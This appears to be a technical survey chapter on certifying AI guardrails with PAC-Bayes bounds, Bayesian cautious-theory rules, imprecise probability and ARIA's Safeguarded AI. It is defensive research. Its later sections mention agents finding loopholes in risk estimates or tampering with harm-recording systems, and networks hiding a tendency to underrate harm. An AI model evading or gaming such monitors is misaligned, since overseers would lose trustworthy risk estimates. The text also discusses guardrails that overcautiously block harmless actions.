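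If a prior spreads its weight equally over a million models, the KL divergence term in the PAC-Bayes bound is $\ln 10^6 = 13.8$ for a posterior that picks one model, but only 6.9 for a posterior spread equally over a thousand good ones. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, describes PAC-Bayes as most valuable when there are many possible models and the good ones cluster together.

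The square-root form is easy to read but weak for rare harms. With a divergence of 13.8, 10,000 cases and no errors, it gives 3.3%. Majumdar and colleagues compute their final numbers from a tighter form,

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat{L}(Q)\,\|\,L(Q)\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\mathrm{kl}(a\,\|\,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ measures how far apart two error rates are. The bound is the largest true risk that satisfies the inequality. In the same example it is 0.22%.

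### A prior that need not be true

The bound holds for any prior $P$, as Majumdar and colleagues stress, so a bad choice of $P$ only loosens it. $P$ determines how the 5% is divided among the models. If the company gives most of the weight to models that turn out to be useless, the model it ends up with has a small share, so its divergence is large and its bound is loose. If the company gave that model no weight at all, the divergence is infinite and the bound is a valid but vacuous 100%.

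A bad Bayesian prior does more damage than a bad PAC-Bayes prior, as happened to the company whose list of possible harm rates left out the true one. That prior was a claim about the world, and the posterior followed from it by Bayes' rule. In PAC-Bayes, the prior and posterior put weights on models the company might adopt, and the company can choose any distribution as its posterior. As Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, no likelihood links the prior and posterior.

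However, the prior must be independent of the sample. A company that could choose $P$ after training would put all the weight on the trained model, making the divergence zero. The guardrail that memorised the log would then get a bound of about 0.08%, a fifth of its true rate.

The prior may depend on data that is not used to compute the bound. The company can use half of its sample to choose $P$ and compute the bound on the other half, which often gives a much smaller divergence but also a smaller $n$. It can also centre the prior on a model that somebody else has trained, provided that model was not trained on the sample.

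### Shorter descriptions, tighter bounds

File size gives a convenient prior for neural networks. Suppose the company fixes in advance a file format in which no valid file is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the numbers $2^{-\text{length}}$ sum to at most one over all valid files, so they can serve as the shares. The penalty for a model with a file of $\ell$ bits is then $\ell \ln 2$, or about 0.69 per bit.

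A model that has learned a simple rule fits in a shorter file than one that has memorised its data. Recording which 40 of 10,000 actions were harmful takes at least about 370 bits, so the memorising guardrail's bound is at least 2.7%, well above its true rate of 0.4%.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, apply this to adaptors, small sets of learned changes that developers add to a large model while leaving the model itself as it was. Their formula shows what the method costs. Take an adaptor of 200 bits that makes no errors on the 10,000 cases that trained it:

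1. A header that gives the file's length adds 14 bits, for a total of 214.
2. The price of the file is $214 \times \ln 2 = 148.3$.
3. The confidence term, at 95%, is $\ln\big((2+\sqrt{2n})/0.05\big) = 7.96$.
4. The sum divided by $n$ is $156.3/10{,}000 = 0.0156$.
5. With no errors, the bound is $1 - e^{-0.0156}$, or about 1.55%.

A model fixed in advance and tested on 10,000 held-out cases without an error gets a bound of 0.03%, about 50 times lower than the adaptor's. Almost all of the difference comes from the adaptor's file size. The adaptor would need about 530,000 training cases without an error to match 0.03%.

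The file must include every choice that depended on the sample. If the company tries 1,000 configurations and keeps the best, recording which one it kept takes 10 bits. If the guardrail is a prompt, the file must include its full text unless the prompt was written before anyone saw the sample. At 8 bits per character, a 500-character prompt takes 4,000 bits, and the bound on its error rate after 10,000 cases without an error is 24%. Compressing the text would lower the bound, but the bound would still be far above a typical target for harm.

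### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb and colleagues tested their method on judges, which are language models that classify another model's output as safe or unsafe. They adapted five existing guardrail models, two versions of Llama Guard 3 and three of Qwen3Guard, to each of four labelled datasets, and computed the bounds on the same examples they used for adaptation. The models had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The bounds treat the existing model as fixed in advance, so only the adaptor adds to the complexity term.

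LoRA, the usual kind of adaptor, adds a pair of small matrices to each of the model's large ones. It gave vacuous bounds for every model on every dataset. Even on BeaverTails, with 300,567 training examples, the LoRA files were between 0.8 million and 28 million bits long. A file of 300,567 bits is long enough to list the label of every example, so a bound based on file length cannot rule out memorisation for files this long.

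Lamb and colleagues therefore designed a much smaller adaptor, LoRA-GT, which learns one to four numbers per layer. These numbers control how strongly fixed random patterns change the model's weights. LoRA-GT rounds them to 2 or 4 bits and stores a single scale for decoding them, where earlier versions stored one for each layer. For the larger Llama Guard, using a single scale reduces the smallest adaptor from 576 bits to 80. The table gives the range over the five models, using the LoRA setting that did best on test data.

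| Dataset | Training examples | LoRA error on test data | LoRA-GT error on test data | LoRA-GT certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the bounds are only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points above the error on test data, which is impressive for bounds computed without held-out data. On Egida, the gap is about 20 points. The best degree of rounding depends on the amount of data. With few examples, 2 bits per number gave the tightest bounds because file size mattered most. With many examples, 4 bits did better because the extra errors from coarser rounding outweighed the benefit of a smaller file.

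The compact adaptors are also less accurate. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss as generally slight, and on BeaverTails it is 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points. But on Aegis, the smaller Llama Guard's error rose from 11.8% with LoRA to 28.2% with LoRA-GT. A company that chooses the adaptor with the best certificate may therefore get a less accurate classifier.

The certificates apply only to the distribution that the examples came from. A new system prompt, a different way of sampling the output or a change in what users ask would all shift that distribution, and Lamb and colleagues leave such cases out of scope. The answers in BeaverTails come from a single model, Alpaca-7B, so a certificate on that dataset does not cover the same judge when it monitors any other model. Lamb and colleagues did not test judges above 8 billion parameters, and they do not know whether such small adaptors would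 work as well on larger ones.

Another possible weakness is that the prior must be independent of the sample. All four datasets are public, and if a guardrail model's original training data included one of them, the prior would depend on the sample and the certificate would be invalid. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of any such overlap.

### When the price is worth paying

A company could instead hold out some of its examples, train on the rest and compute an ordinary bound from the held-out examples. Lamb and colleagues found that PAC-Bayes gave better bounds when the held-out share was very small, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out bound became better at a share of about 10% on Egida (about 80 examples) and OpenAI Moderation (about 130), and at about 1% on Aegis (about 290). On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other.

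Holding data out also lets the company keep the more accurate LoRA adaptor, because model size does not affect a held-out bound. If LoRA made 8 errors on 79 held-out Egida examples, in line with its test error, its bound would be about 20%, roughly half the PAC-Bayes bound for LoRA-GT. Training on 10% fewer examples would have to reduce accuracy a lot to cancel that advantage.

PAC-Bayes makes most sense when labels are so scarce that even 80 of them matter for training, and when a bound in the tens of percent is still useful. It also suits a company that wants to choose between many models after seeing the data, since one guarantee covers them all. The same property lets the company train on the bound, looking for the model with the lowest certified risk instead of the lowest training error. The tutorial *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) describes researchers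 using PAC-Bayes both to certify robots and to train them.

For rare harms, the complexity penalty is usually too large for the bound to be useful. In the company's log, 0.4% of all proposed actions are harmful, so the company can certify a harm rate of at most about 0.5% with no guardrail. A guardrail built from a 200-bit adaptor that lets no harmful action through in training has a PAC-Bayes bound of 1.55%, and even the 80-bit adaptor only lowers the bound to 0.7%. The guardrail may be working very well, but the company needs held-out data to show it.

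Lamb and colleagues point out that, if the monitored model changes, the company can recompute the certificate for the same adaptor with one pass over newly labelled examples. Because the adaptor is already fixed, those examples are held-out data, so the company can also use the ordinary bound here, which has no penalty for file size.

### Certificates for policies

In robotics, the learned model to certify is a policy, a rule that chooses the robot's next action from its sensor readings. Majumdar and colleagues trained policies on sets of example environments, assigned each run a loss between 0 and 1, and chose the posterior that minimised the PAC-Bayes bound. Each run in an environment counts as one case, so the steps within a run can depend on one another in any way, provided the environments are drawn independently.

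With 1,000 simulated environments, they certified that a ground vehicle would avoid all obstacles in at least 87.9% of new ones, so it would fail in at most 12.1%. With 2,000 objects, they certified that a robot arm would grasp a new object at least 70.6% of the time, a failure rate of at most 29.4%. For a small drone, also with 1,000 simulated environments, the certified success rate was 88.6%, a failure rate of at most 11.4%.

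They also flew the real drone, and it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. This agrees with the certificate but adds little to it, since two failures in 20 trials would by themselves support only an upper bound of about 28% on the failure rate. The certificate covers environments like the simulated ones, so how well it applies to real flights depends on how closely the simulation matches them.

PAC-Bayes theory fits reinforcement learning less well because the basic bound assumes bounded losses and i.i.d. data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that typical problems violate both assumptions. Each state depends on the one before, so 1,000 consecutive steps contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones.

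Tasdighi and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by certifying a policy after training. They trained policies for five simulated walking robots, froze the policies and ran each for 100 episodes. They fitted a small network to predict a policy's return, meaning its total reward with later rewards counting for less, and computed a PAC-Bayes bound on the prediction error with $\delta = 0.025$. To get a good prior, they divided the 100 episodes into six parts of 3 to 50 episodes and used the result from each part as the prior for the next. This made the bounds about as tight as those from simpler methods with twice as much data.

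Tasdighi and colleagues compared the bounds with the prediction errors on 100 further episodes. The correlation between the two was above 0.9 for almost all of the robots when the policies were fully trained, and 0.65 for barely trained policies on the least stable robot. A high correlation is useful for comparing policies, since those with higher bounds tend to have larger errors, but a bound that was always ten times too high would also correlate perfectly. The bound applies to the network's error in predicting the return, so it bounds harm only indirectly. The data are also only approximately independent, because keeping every third or fifth step reduces the dependence within an episode without removing it. They tested one training algorithm in one simulator and name a physical robot as the next step.

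Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, put the dependence into the bound itself. Their certificate is a lower limit on the expected return, equal to the observed average return over $T$ runs minus

$$R_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma^{2H}}{T(1-\gamma^2)}\;\tau\,\Big(\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{\sqrt{2}}{\delta}\Big)}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $H$ is the number of steps in a run, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. The mixing time $\tau$ is roughly the number of steps after which the starting point no longer matters.

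Zitouni and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, with 100 runs of up to 500 steps, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 90% confidence. With these values and a divergence of zero, the formula subtracts about 1% of the highest possible return if the mixing time is 1, and about 37% if it is 1,000. They also used the bound during training, recomputing it every 20,000 steps and adjusting the policy to improve the bound. On a simulated running robot, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps and tightened as the policy improved, while performance stayed competitive with the standard algorithm they had started from.

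The prior in this method moves towards the posterior as training proceeds. This is valid because each new certificate uses fresh runs that had no influence on the prior. But a training run of a million steps produces 50 certificates, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, so the guarantee allows for about five wrong ones. A company relying on the certificate from the best moment in training would have to correct for having selected it.

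The mixing time is a more serious problem. Zitouni and colleagues estimate it from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades and, as a precaution, use the highest estimate so far. Overestimating it only loosens the certificate, as a bad prior does, but underestimating it makes the certificate too tight, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

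## Bayesian world models: bounding harm with the most cautious plausible theory

Calibration and PAC-Bayes bound how often a guardrail fails over many actions, but they help little with a single unusual action. Suppose the company's agent proposes to delete a two-terabyte directory that looks unused. The log contains 30 earlier deletions, each of a few files, and the company could recover the files every time. By the rule of three, the risk that the next small deletion can't be recovered is at most 10%. The log provides no bound for a large deletion because it contains no large deletions. An engineer who knows how the storage system treats deleted files would still have a well-founded opinion about the risk.

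A Bayesian world model can use that knowledge. It holds many theories of how the world works and weights each by its plausibility. Each theory gives a probability to every state that the action could lead to. Bengio and colleagues (2024) calculate the probability of harm from an action under each theory by multiplying the probability of each state by the probability that the state is harmful, then adding the products. The data need not include any harm, so a theory of how the storage system works can put the risk of losing the customer database at 2% even if the company has never lost a database.

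The bound applies to this action in this context, and it can improve without new data because, as Bengio points out, more computation brings estimates of the posterior closer to the exact one. The growth in computing power that makes agents more dangerous could therefore also make the bounds on their harm more accurate.

The approach also allows for changing conditions. Bengio and colleagues (2026) assume that the same mechanisms produce past and future events, as with the laws of physics. Next month's actions may therefore look nothing like last month's, provided the storage system still works the same way.

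### Three theories about a deletion

The bound can be explained with a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. If the committee votes on the probability of harm, the majority may outvote the correct member. But the highest probability that any member gives is at least as high as the correct member's. Real theories are not equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues look for the most cautious theory, meaning the one that gives the highest probability of harm, among those that are plausible enough.

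Suppose the company has three theories about what happens to deleted files. The files may go to an unlimited recycle bin, to a faulty bin that occasionally loses something, or to a small bin that drops whatever does not fit. The company starts with an invented weight of one third on each theory.

| Theory | Chance of recovering a small deletion | Chance of 30 recoveries in a row | Posterior after the log | Chance that the large deletion loses data |
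|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited bin | 100% | 100% | 56% | 0.1% |
| Faulty bin | 99% | 74% | 42% | 5% |
| Small bin | 90% | 4.2% | 2.4% | 60% |

Averaging the last column by posterior weight gives a 3.6% chance of losing data. This is the standard Bayesian prediction, and it is right for someone who accepts the weights. It is not an upper bound on the risk, because the risk is 60% if the small-bin theory is true.

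### The bound for independent data

The simpler of the two main results assumes that the observations are i.i.d. and that the true theory starts with a weight above zero. The true theory's posterior then approaches 100% as data accumulate, so it eventually stays above that of any rival. The rule multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability and uses the harm probability of the theory with the largest product.

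For the proof, let $w_*$ and $h_*$ be the posterior and harm probability of the true theory, and $w$ and $h$ those of the theory that the rule selects. The true theory has the highest posterior, so $w_* h \ge w h$. The selected theory has the largest product of posterior and harm probability, so $w h \ge w_* h_*$. Therefore $w_* h \ge w_* h_*$, and dividing by $w_*$ gives $h \ge h_*$.

In the example, the products are 0.06% for the unlimited bin, 2.1% for the faulty bin and 1.4% for the small bin. The rule selects the faulty bin and gives a bound of 5%. If the small-bin theory is true, this bound is too low by a factor of 12. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees a correct bound only once the log is long enough, without specifying how long that is.

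The time the bound takes to become reliable depends on how different the theories' predictions are. If the faulty-bin theory is true, for instance, the unlimited-bin theory remains more probable until the first lost file, which takes 100 deletions on average. A company that does not know which theory is true cannot tell whether the bound is reliable yet. The result also requires every two theories to predict different data, so it does not apply when theories disagree only about harms nobody has observed.

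### The bound when the agent shapes its own data

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely i.i.d. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second result that doesn't assume i.i.d. data. It limits how far unlucky data can lower the posterior probability of the true theory.

Let $w_j$ be the current weight of theory $j$, and $P_j(z)$ the probability it gives to seeing $z$ next. A star marks the true theory. After the next observation, the expected value of one divided by the true theory's weight is

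$$\sum_z P_*(z)\,\frac{\sum_j w_j P_j(z)}{w_* P_*(z)} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \sum_z P_j(z)}{w_*} = \frac{1}{w_*}.$$

The true probability $P_*(z)$ cancels, and each theory's probabilities add up to one, so the expected inverse of the true theory's weight does not change. (It falls if a rival gives positive probability to observations that the truth rules out.) Suppose the small-bin theory is true and its weight starts at one third, so the inverse is 3. The next deletion is recoverable with probability 90%, which raises the inverse to 3.21, and unrecoverable with probability 10%, which lowers it to 1.1, so the average is still 3.

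Ville's inequality applies to any quantity that is never negative and does not rise on average. The chance that such a quantity ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. So there is at most a 5% chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below a twentieth of its prior weight, however long the company keeps watching.

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a cut-off $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail always keeps the true theory, so the bound is never below the true probability of harm.

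With a prior weight of one third and $\delta = 0.05$, the cut-off must be below 1.67%, say 1.5%. The small-bin theory has a posterior of 2.4%, so the guardrail keeps it, and the bound on the proposed deletion is 60%. After 35 recoveries in a row, its posterior would be 1.4%, so the guardrail would drop it and the bound would fall to 5%. If the small-bin theory is true, the chance of 35 recoveries in a row is 2.5%, within the 5% that the guarantee allows.

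This is a coverage guarantee like the one behind the rule of three, and ordinary Bayesian limits do not have one. After 23 recoveries, the small-bin theory has a posterior of 4.7%, so a Bayesian could report with 95% probability that the risk of the large deletion is at most 5%. But if the small-bin theory is true, 23 recoveries in a row happen 8.9% of the time, so that limit would be wrong more than 5% of the time. The cautious bound is right often enough under each of the three theories, while the Bayesian limit is only right often enough on average over them.

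This guarantee covers more than the calibration guarantees do. It holds at every step and for every possible action at once, so the company can check it as often as it likes, and it still holds when an agent chooses its actions in response to earlier results. But it requires that the true theory be in the model and that the company know a lower limit on that theory's prior weight.

Another version of the bound, with no cut-off, divides the largest product of a theory's posterior and harm probability by $\delta$ times the prior weight of the truth. In the example this gives 125%, which is vacuous. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer the version with the cut-off, although they note that finding the set of theories to keep is much harder than approximating the posterior.

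### How small the cut-off has to be

One third is a generous prior weight for the true theory. If its prior weight is one in a million, then for $\delta = 0.05$ the cut-off must be below 5 in 100 million. As many as 20 million equally plausible theories could pass that cut-off, and the guardrail has to use the highest probability of harm that any of them gives.

Bad theories do drop out quickly when the data contradict them. With such a low cut-off, the company would need about 160 recoveries in a row to eliminate the small-bin theory, instead of 35. The number grows slowly because each recovery multiplies the theory's relative weight by 0.9, so the penalty for a low prior weight is logarithmic, as in PAC-Bayes.

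No stronger guarantee holds in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories, where one possible first observation has probability $\delta$ under the true theory and 100% under its rival, and every later observation is equally likely under both. If that first observation occurs, the true theory's weight drops to roughly $\delta$ times its prior weight and never recovers. A higher cut-off would then permanently exclude the true theory.

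### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, and learns from the rewards. Their bandit has 10 arms, each with 10 yes-or-no features visible to the agent. A hidden list determines which features add to the reward, and each reward also includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists and updates these weights after every reward.

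The bandit explodes if a reward exceeds a limit, which ends the episode. If an arm's average reward equals the limit, choosing it causes an explosion half the time. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, under several limits on the acceptable probability of harm. One used the true harm probability, which no real guardrail could know. Another used the average over theories, a third used the i.i.d. rule, and the fourth used the cut-off rule.

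- The guardrail that knew the truth had almost no deaths at strict limits and many at a limit of 10%. At a 10% risk per step, an agent has a 93% chance of dying within 25 steps.
- The average over theories had no deaths at strict limits. At looser limits it died often and generally earned less than the guardrail that knew the truth.
- The cut-off rule with $\alpha$ close to 1 rejected few actions and died often. With $\alpha$ close to 0 it rejected almost everything, so it had few deaths and little reward. In between, it did about as well as the average over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse.
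- The i.i.d. rule, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as cautious as the cut-off rule with a low $\alpha$.

The cautious rules therefore did not clearly beat the plain Bayesian average in this game. In a separate run without a guardrail or explosions, Bengio and colleagues checked how often the bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. For larger values of $\alpha$, this happened far more often than the theorem guarantees, but the guarantee is weak there. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, 95% confidence requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, and the theorem guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above about 0.001.

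The good average also hid a serious failure. When $\alpha$ was large, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms with a true harm probability of 50%. A guardrail is meant to catch such dangerous arms, but the harmless ones offset these errors in the average.

The game also meets every requirement of the Bayesian method. The hidden list is always one of the 1,024 that the agent considers, its prior weight is known, and a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The game therefore shows how the rules trade reward for safety when the method's assumptions hold, but it doesn't test those assumptions.

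### If the truth is missing from the model

The most common objection to Bayesian bounds is that no model of the real world contains the exact truth. In an earlier example, the posterior settled on the wrong harm rate, but Bengio and colleagues describe a case in which it never settles. The true theory is a fair coin, but the model gives weight only to two biased coins, one that lands heads, say, 60% of the time and one that lands heads 40% of the time. The evidence for one over the other follows a random walk, so the posterior swings forever between near certainty in one and near certainty in the other.

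They reply that, for i.i.d. data, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to the truth, as measured by how well they predict the data. This is somewhat reassuring for ordinary predictions but less so for harm, because a theory can predict everyday events nearly perfectly and still be badly wrong about disasters, which contribute almost nothing to the data.

Bengio and colleagues took a bolder approach in a 2026 paper, making the model broad enough to include the truth. The theories can be computer programs of any length, and the prior favours short ones. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a program can carry out any calculation that a definite procedure can, which implies that every known scientific model can be written as a program. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues had also proposed preferring simpler theories among those that fit the data.

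This makes realizability much more believable, but it gives the true theory less prior weight. If each additional bit halves a theory's weight, a true theory of 1,000 bits has a prior weight of about $10^{-301}$, and the cut-off for 95% confidence is below $10^{-302}$. About 6,600 recoveries in a row would still be enough to eliminate the small-bin theory, because the number of recoveries needed grows only logarithmically as the cut-off shrinks.

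### Theories the data cannot rule out

The problem comes from false theories that the data never contradict. One such theory is the true theory plus one exception, that deleting a particular directory destroys the company's backups. The exception might take another 50 bits to write down, so this theory starts with $2^{-50}$, or about $10^{-15}$, of the true theory's weight. The two theories agree about everything in the log, so the ratio of their weights never changes. With a cut-off of $10^{-302}$, the guardrail keeps the false theory and blocks the deletion. A similar theory exists for every action that the agent has not yet tried, so the guardrail blocks all of them.

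Some simple theories may rate harmless actions as harmful however much data the company collects. Bengio and colleagues ask, as an open problem, whether anyone can limit how much this hampers the agent. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour, but a demonstration would refute the exceptions only for the actions the mentor takes.

The company could also raise the cut-off. At $\alpha = 10^{-9}$ the guardrail ignores the theory about the backups and can approve the deletion. But the 95% guarantee then holds only if the truth had a prior weight above 2 in 100 million, which under this prior means a description of at most about 25 bits. No realistic theory of a company's software is that short. The prior should probably include what science and the software's documentation have established, which would give the truth far more weight. But the guarantee would then depend on a judgement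 of how much more, which the company cannot check against its data.

Keeping rival theories that the data cannot tell apart leads the guardrail to block harmless deletions, but it can also stop an agent from making a harmful action look harmless by tampering with the system that records harm. One theory may predict the harm that occurs and another the harm that the system records. As long as the recording works, the two make the same predictions, so the data do not favor either, and a low enough cut-off keeps both. If the theory about real harm treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt, before there is any example to learn from.

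### Approximating the posterior with a neural network

Nobody can calculate the posterior over all computer programs, so the plan is to train a neural network to estimate it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes this Predictor as a network of theories that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns a probability. To keep the network from treating people's claims as facts, the design would record "the manual states that deletions are reversible" as a claim by the manual's writers, and consider whether deletions are reversible as a separate question.

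In 2024 Bengio and colleagues left open how to correct for the network's errors and how to make sure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The 2026 paper answers the first question with a safety margin. If the network's estimates are within 0.3 percentage points of the posterior and the company accepts a risk of 1%, the company should block every action that the network rates at 0.7% or more.

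The size of the margin depends on the assumption that, as training continues, the network approaches the posterior for all but a shrinking share of the questions it is asked in use. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some rare questions may still get overconfident answers. Accuracy on average gives little protection against an agent that searches for those questions, and their analysis does not cover adversarial questions. They also leave measuring the error to future work. The company could not measure it from held-out cases alone, because it would need the exact posterior for comparison.

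Unlike the guardrail in the 2024 theorems, the newer one averages over theories to estimate the probability of harm if an answer is released and if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the risk too much. This avoids the search for a cautious theory and much of the overcaution, but it does not bound the true risk. For the large deletion, the average is 3.6%, while the theory that the 2024 rule relies on puts the risk at 60%.

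### What the 2026 theorem bounds

The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns a different risk, that training produces a network with a hidden tendency to underestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues call a network dangerous if putting it into use, with its own guardrail, would raise the risk of a specified harm above a set limit, as judged by the exact posterior. They group networks by their loss, meaning how far their answers are from the posterior, and prove that

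$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous network}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any loss group among random, untrained networks. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one random network in a billion is dangerous in any loss group, and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million. The proof only sums over the loss groups, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small.

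They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards the network for the effects of its answers in the world. Training therefore does not directly favour dangerous networks, which could become more common only by accident. They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of networks make each error and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$.

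They present that figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence, but the figure depends almost entirely on independence. A network that consistently underrates slow psychological harm would make all 10,000 errors because of a single flaw, and such a flaw could be far more common than 10,000 independent errors. Their appendix allows for this possibility, noting that dangerous networks can stop being rare if the harmful errors lie in directions that the loss barely penalises.

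Nobody can compute either number in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose training many networks and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar loss. This search could refute the claim that dangerous networks are rare by finding many of them, but it could not confirm the claim.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or more capable agents built on top of the Predictor. The argument also does not cover harms whose probability the posterior underestimates, which the 2024 bounds were meant to guard against.

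Even the exact posterior might not make a safe guardrail, because small increases in risk can accumulate over many answers. The guardrail limits how much each answer may raise the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of harm to the chance of no harm. If each of 1,000 answers raises the log-odds by 0.01 and the increases add, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000, and a one-in-a-million risk becomes about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate condition, which a company has to check or assume for each use.

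## Sets of probabilities, and where they agree with coverage guarantees

The 3.6% risk for the large deletion came from giving each of the three storage theories a starting weight of one third, without any reason for that choice. An engineer who has watched small recycle bins overflow might start with 80% on the small-bin theory, and a colleague might start with 10%. With imprecise probability, the company can keep every prior it cannot rule out, update each one on the same log, and report the lowest and highest resulting risks.

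Suppose the guardrail accepts any prior that gives each theory at least 10%. The lowest and highest probabilities of losing data then come from the priors that put 80% on a single theory. After the 30 recoveries, the prior that favours the unlimited bin gives the lower probability, 0.8%, and the prior that favours the small bin gives the upper probability, 11.6%. If the company tolerates a 15% risk, the deletion is acceptable under every accepted prior, and if it tolerates 0.5%, the deletion is unacceptable under all of them. If the limit is 5%, the answer depends on the prior, so the guardrail can pass the decision to a person.

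Some evidence suggests that suspending judgement in this way is worthwhile. *Imprecise Dirichlet process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues, 2014) presents a test of whether one medical treatment works better than another, which gives no verdict when the priors in its set disagree. With 20 observations, this happened in up to nearly 20% of cases, and in those cases the standard test, which always gives a verdict, did no better than a coin toss.

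An upper probability bounds the true risk only if the set contains the truth. Every accepted prior mixes the small-bin theory with the two safer theories, which keeps the upper probability down to 11.6%. If the small-bin theory is true, the real risk is 60%, about five times as high. The 11.6% bounds only the risk that someone with an acceptable prior could assign. To bound the true risk, the company would have to add each theory on its own to the set, which would raise the upper probability to 60%.

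Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, note that researchers in this field often assume that the set contains the true distribution. They consider this assumption milder than it looks, because people who are less certain will generally use a wider set, and they point to statistical tests that check such sets against data. But widening the set helps only if it extends the set toward the true distribution.

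### Safeguarded AI

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme whose mathematics is meant to handle this kind of uncertainty. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposes a gatekeeper, an AI system that lets another system act only within limits that people have agreed. Dalrymple, also the first author of the paper on guaranteed-safe AI, wanted a probability bound that holds for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions, because tests cover only a finite set of questions. A prior over starting conditions would instead give an average, which could hide a bad case with a small weight.

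His thesis therefore calls for world models that can represent both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Such a model can leave a quantity without a probability distribution when nobody has grounds for choosing one. Suppose the company's storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days. The company has good data showing that recovery fails 1% of the time in the first week and 4% of the time in the last, but it has no data on when a user will notice that a file is missing. The model can state the failure rates as probabilities, list the possible delays without weights, and give an upper probability of 4% that recovery fails.

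In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), a new programme director, Ammann, set out a second version of the thesis. It keeps the aim of one framework for both kinds of uncertainty and describes progress as a move from deterministic to probabilistic to "imprecise probabilistic models". One of its example specifications is an upper bound on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

ARIA has changed its plan for getting there, moving £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to rapid AI progress, which made specialised systems a worse investment than better tools for general ones. Ammann also considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme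 will end in late 2027, and still hopes to deliver the common framework. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

### Starting from ignorance

The strongest argument for using sets of priors instead of a single prior concerns someone who knows nothing. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) set out two principles for that person in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*. The symmetry principle is that someone with no information has no reason to favour one outcome over another. The embedding principle is that the probability of an event should not depend on how finely we divide the alternatives.

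Equal weights satisfy the first principle but violate the second. They give disclosure of private data a probability of one half if the company lists two outcomes, disclosure and no disclosure, but one quarter if it lists the classifier's four outcomes. The statistician Peter Walley proved that the only coherent answer satisfying both principles is to give every event that is neither certain nor impossible a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, which no single distribution can express.

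If complete ignorance is represented by the set of all priors, harmless actions never lower the upper probability of harm. The set includes a prior that puts all its weight on a harm rate of 90%, and that prior still gives 90% after 10,000 harmless actions. The set also includes such priors for 99%, 99.9% and rates even closer to 100%, so the upper probability stays at 100%.

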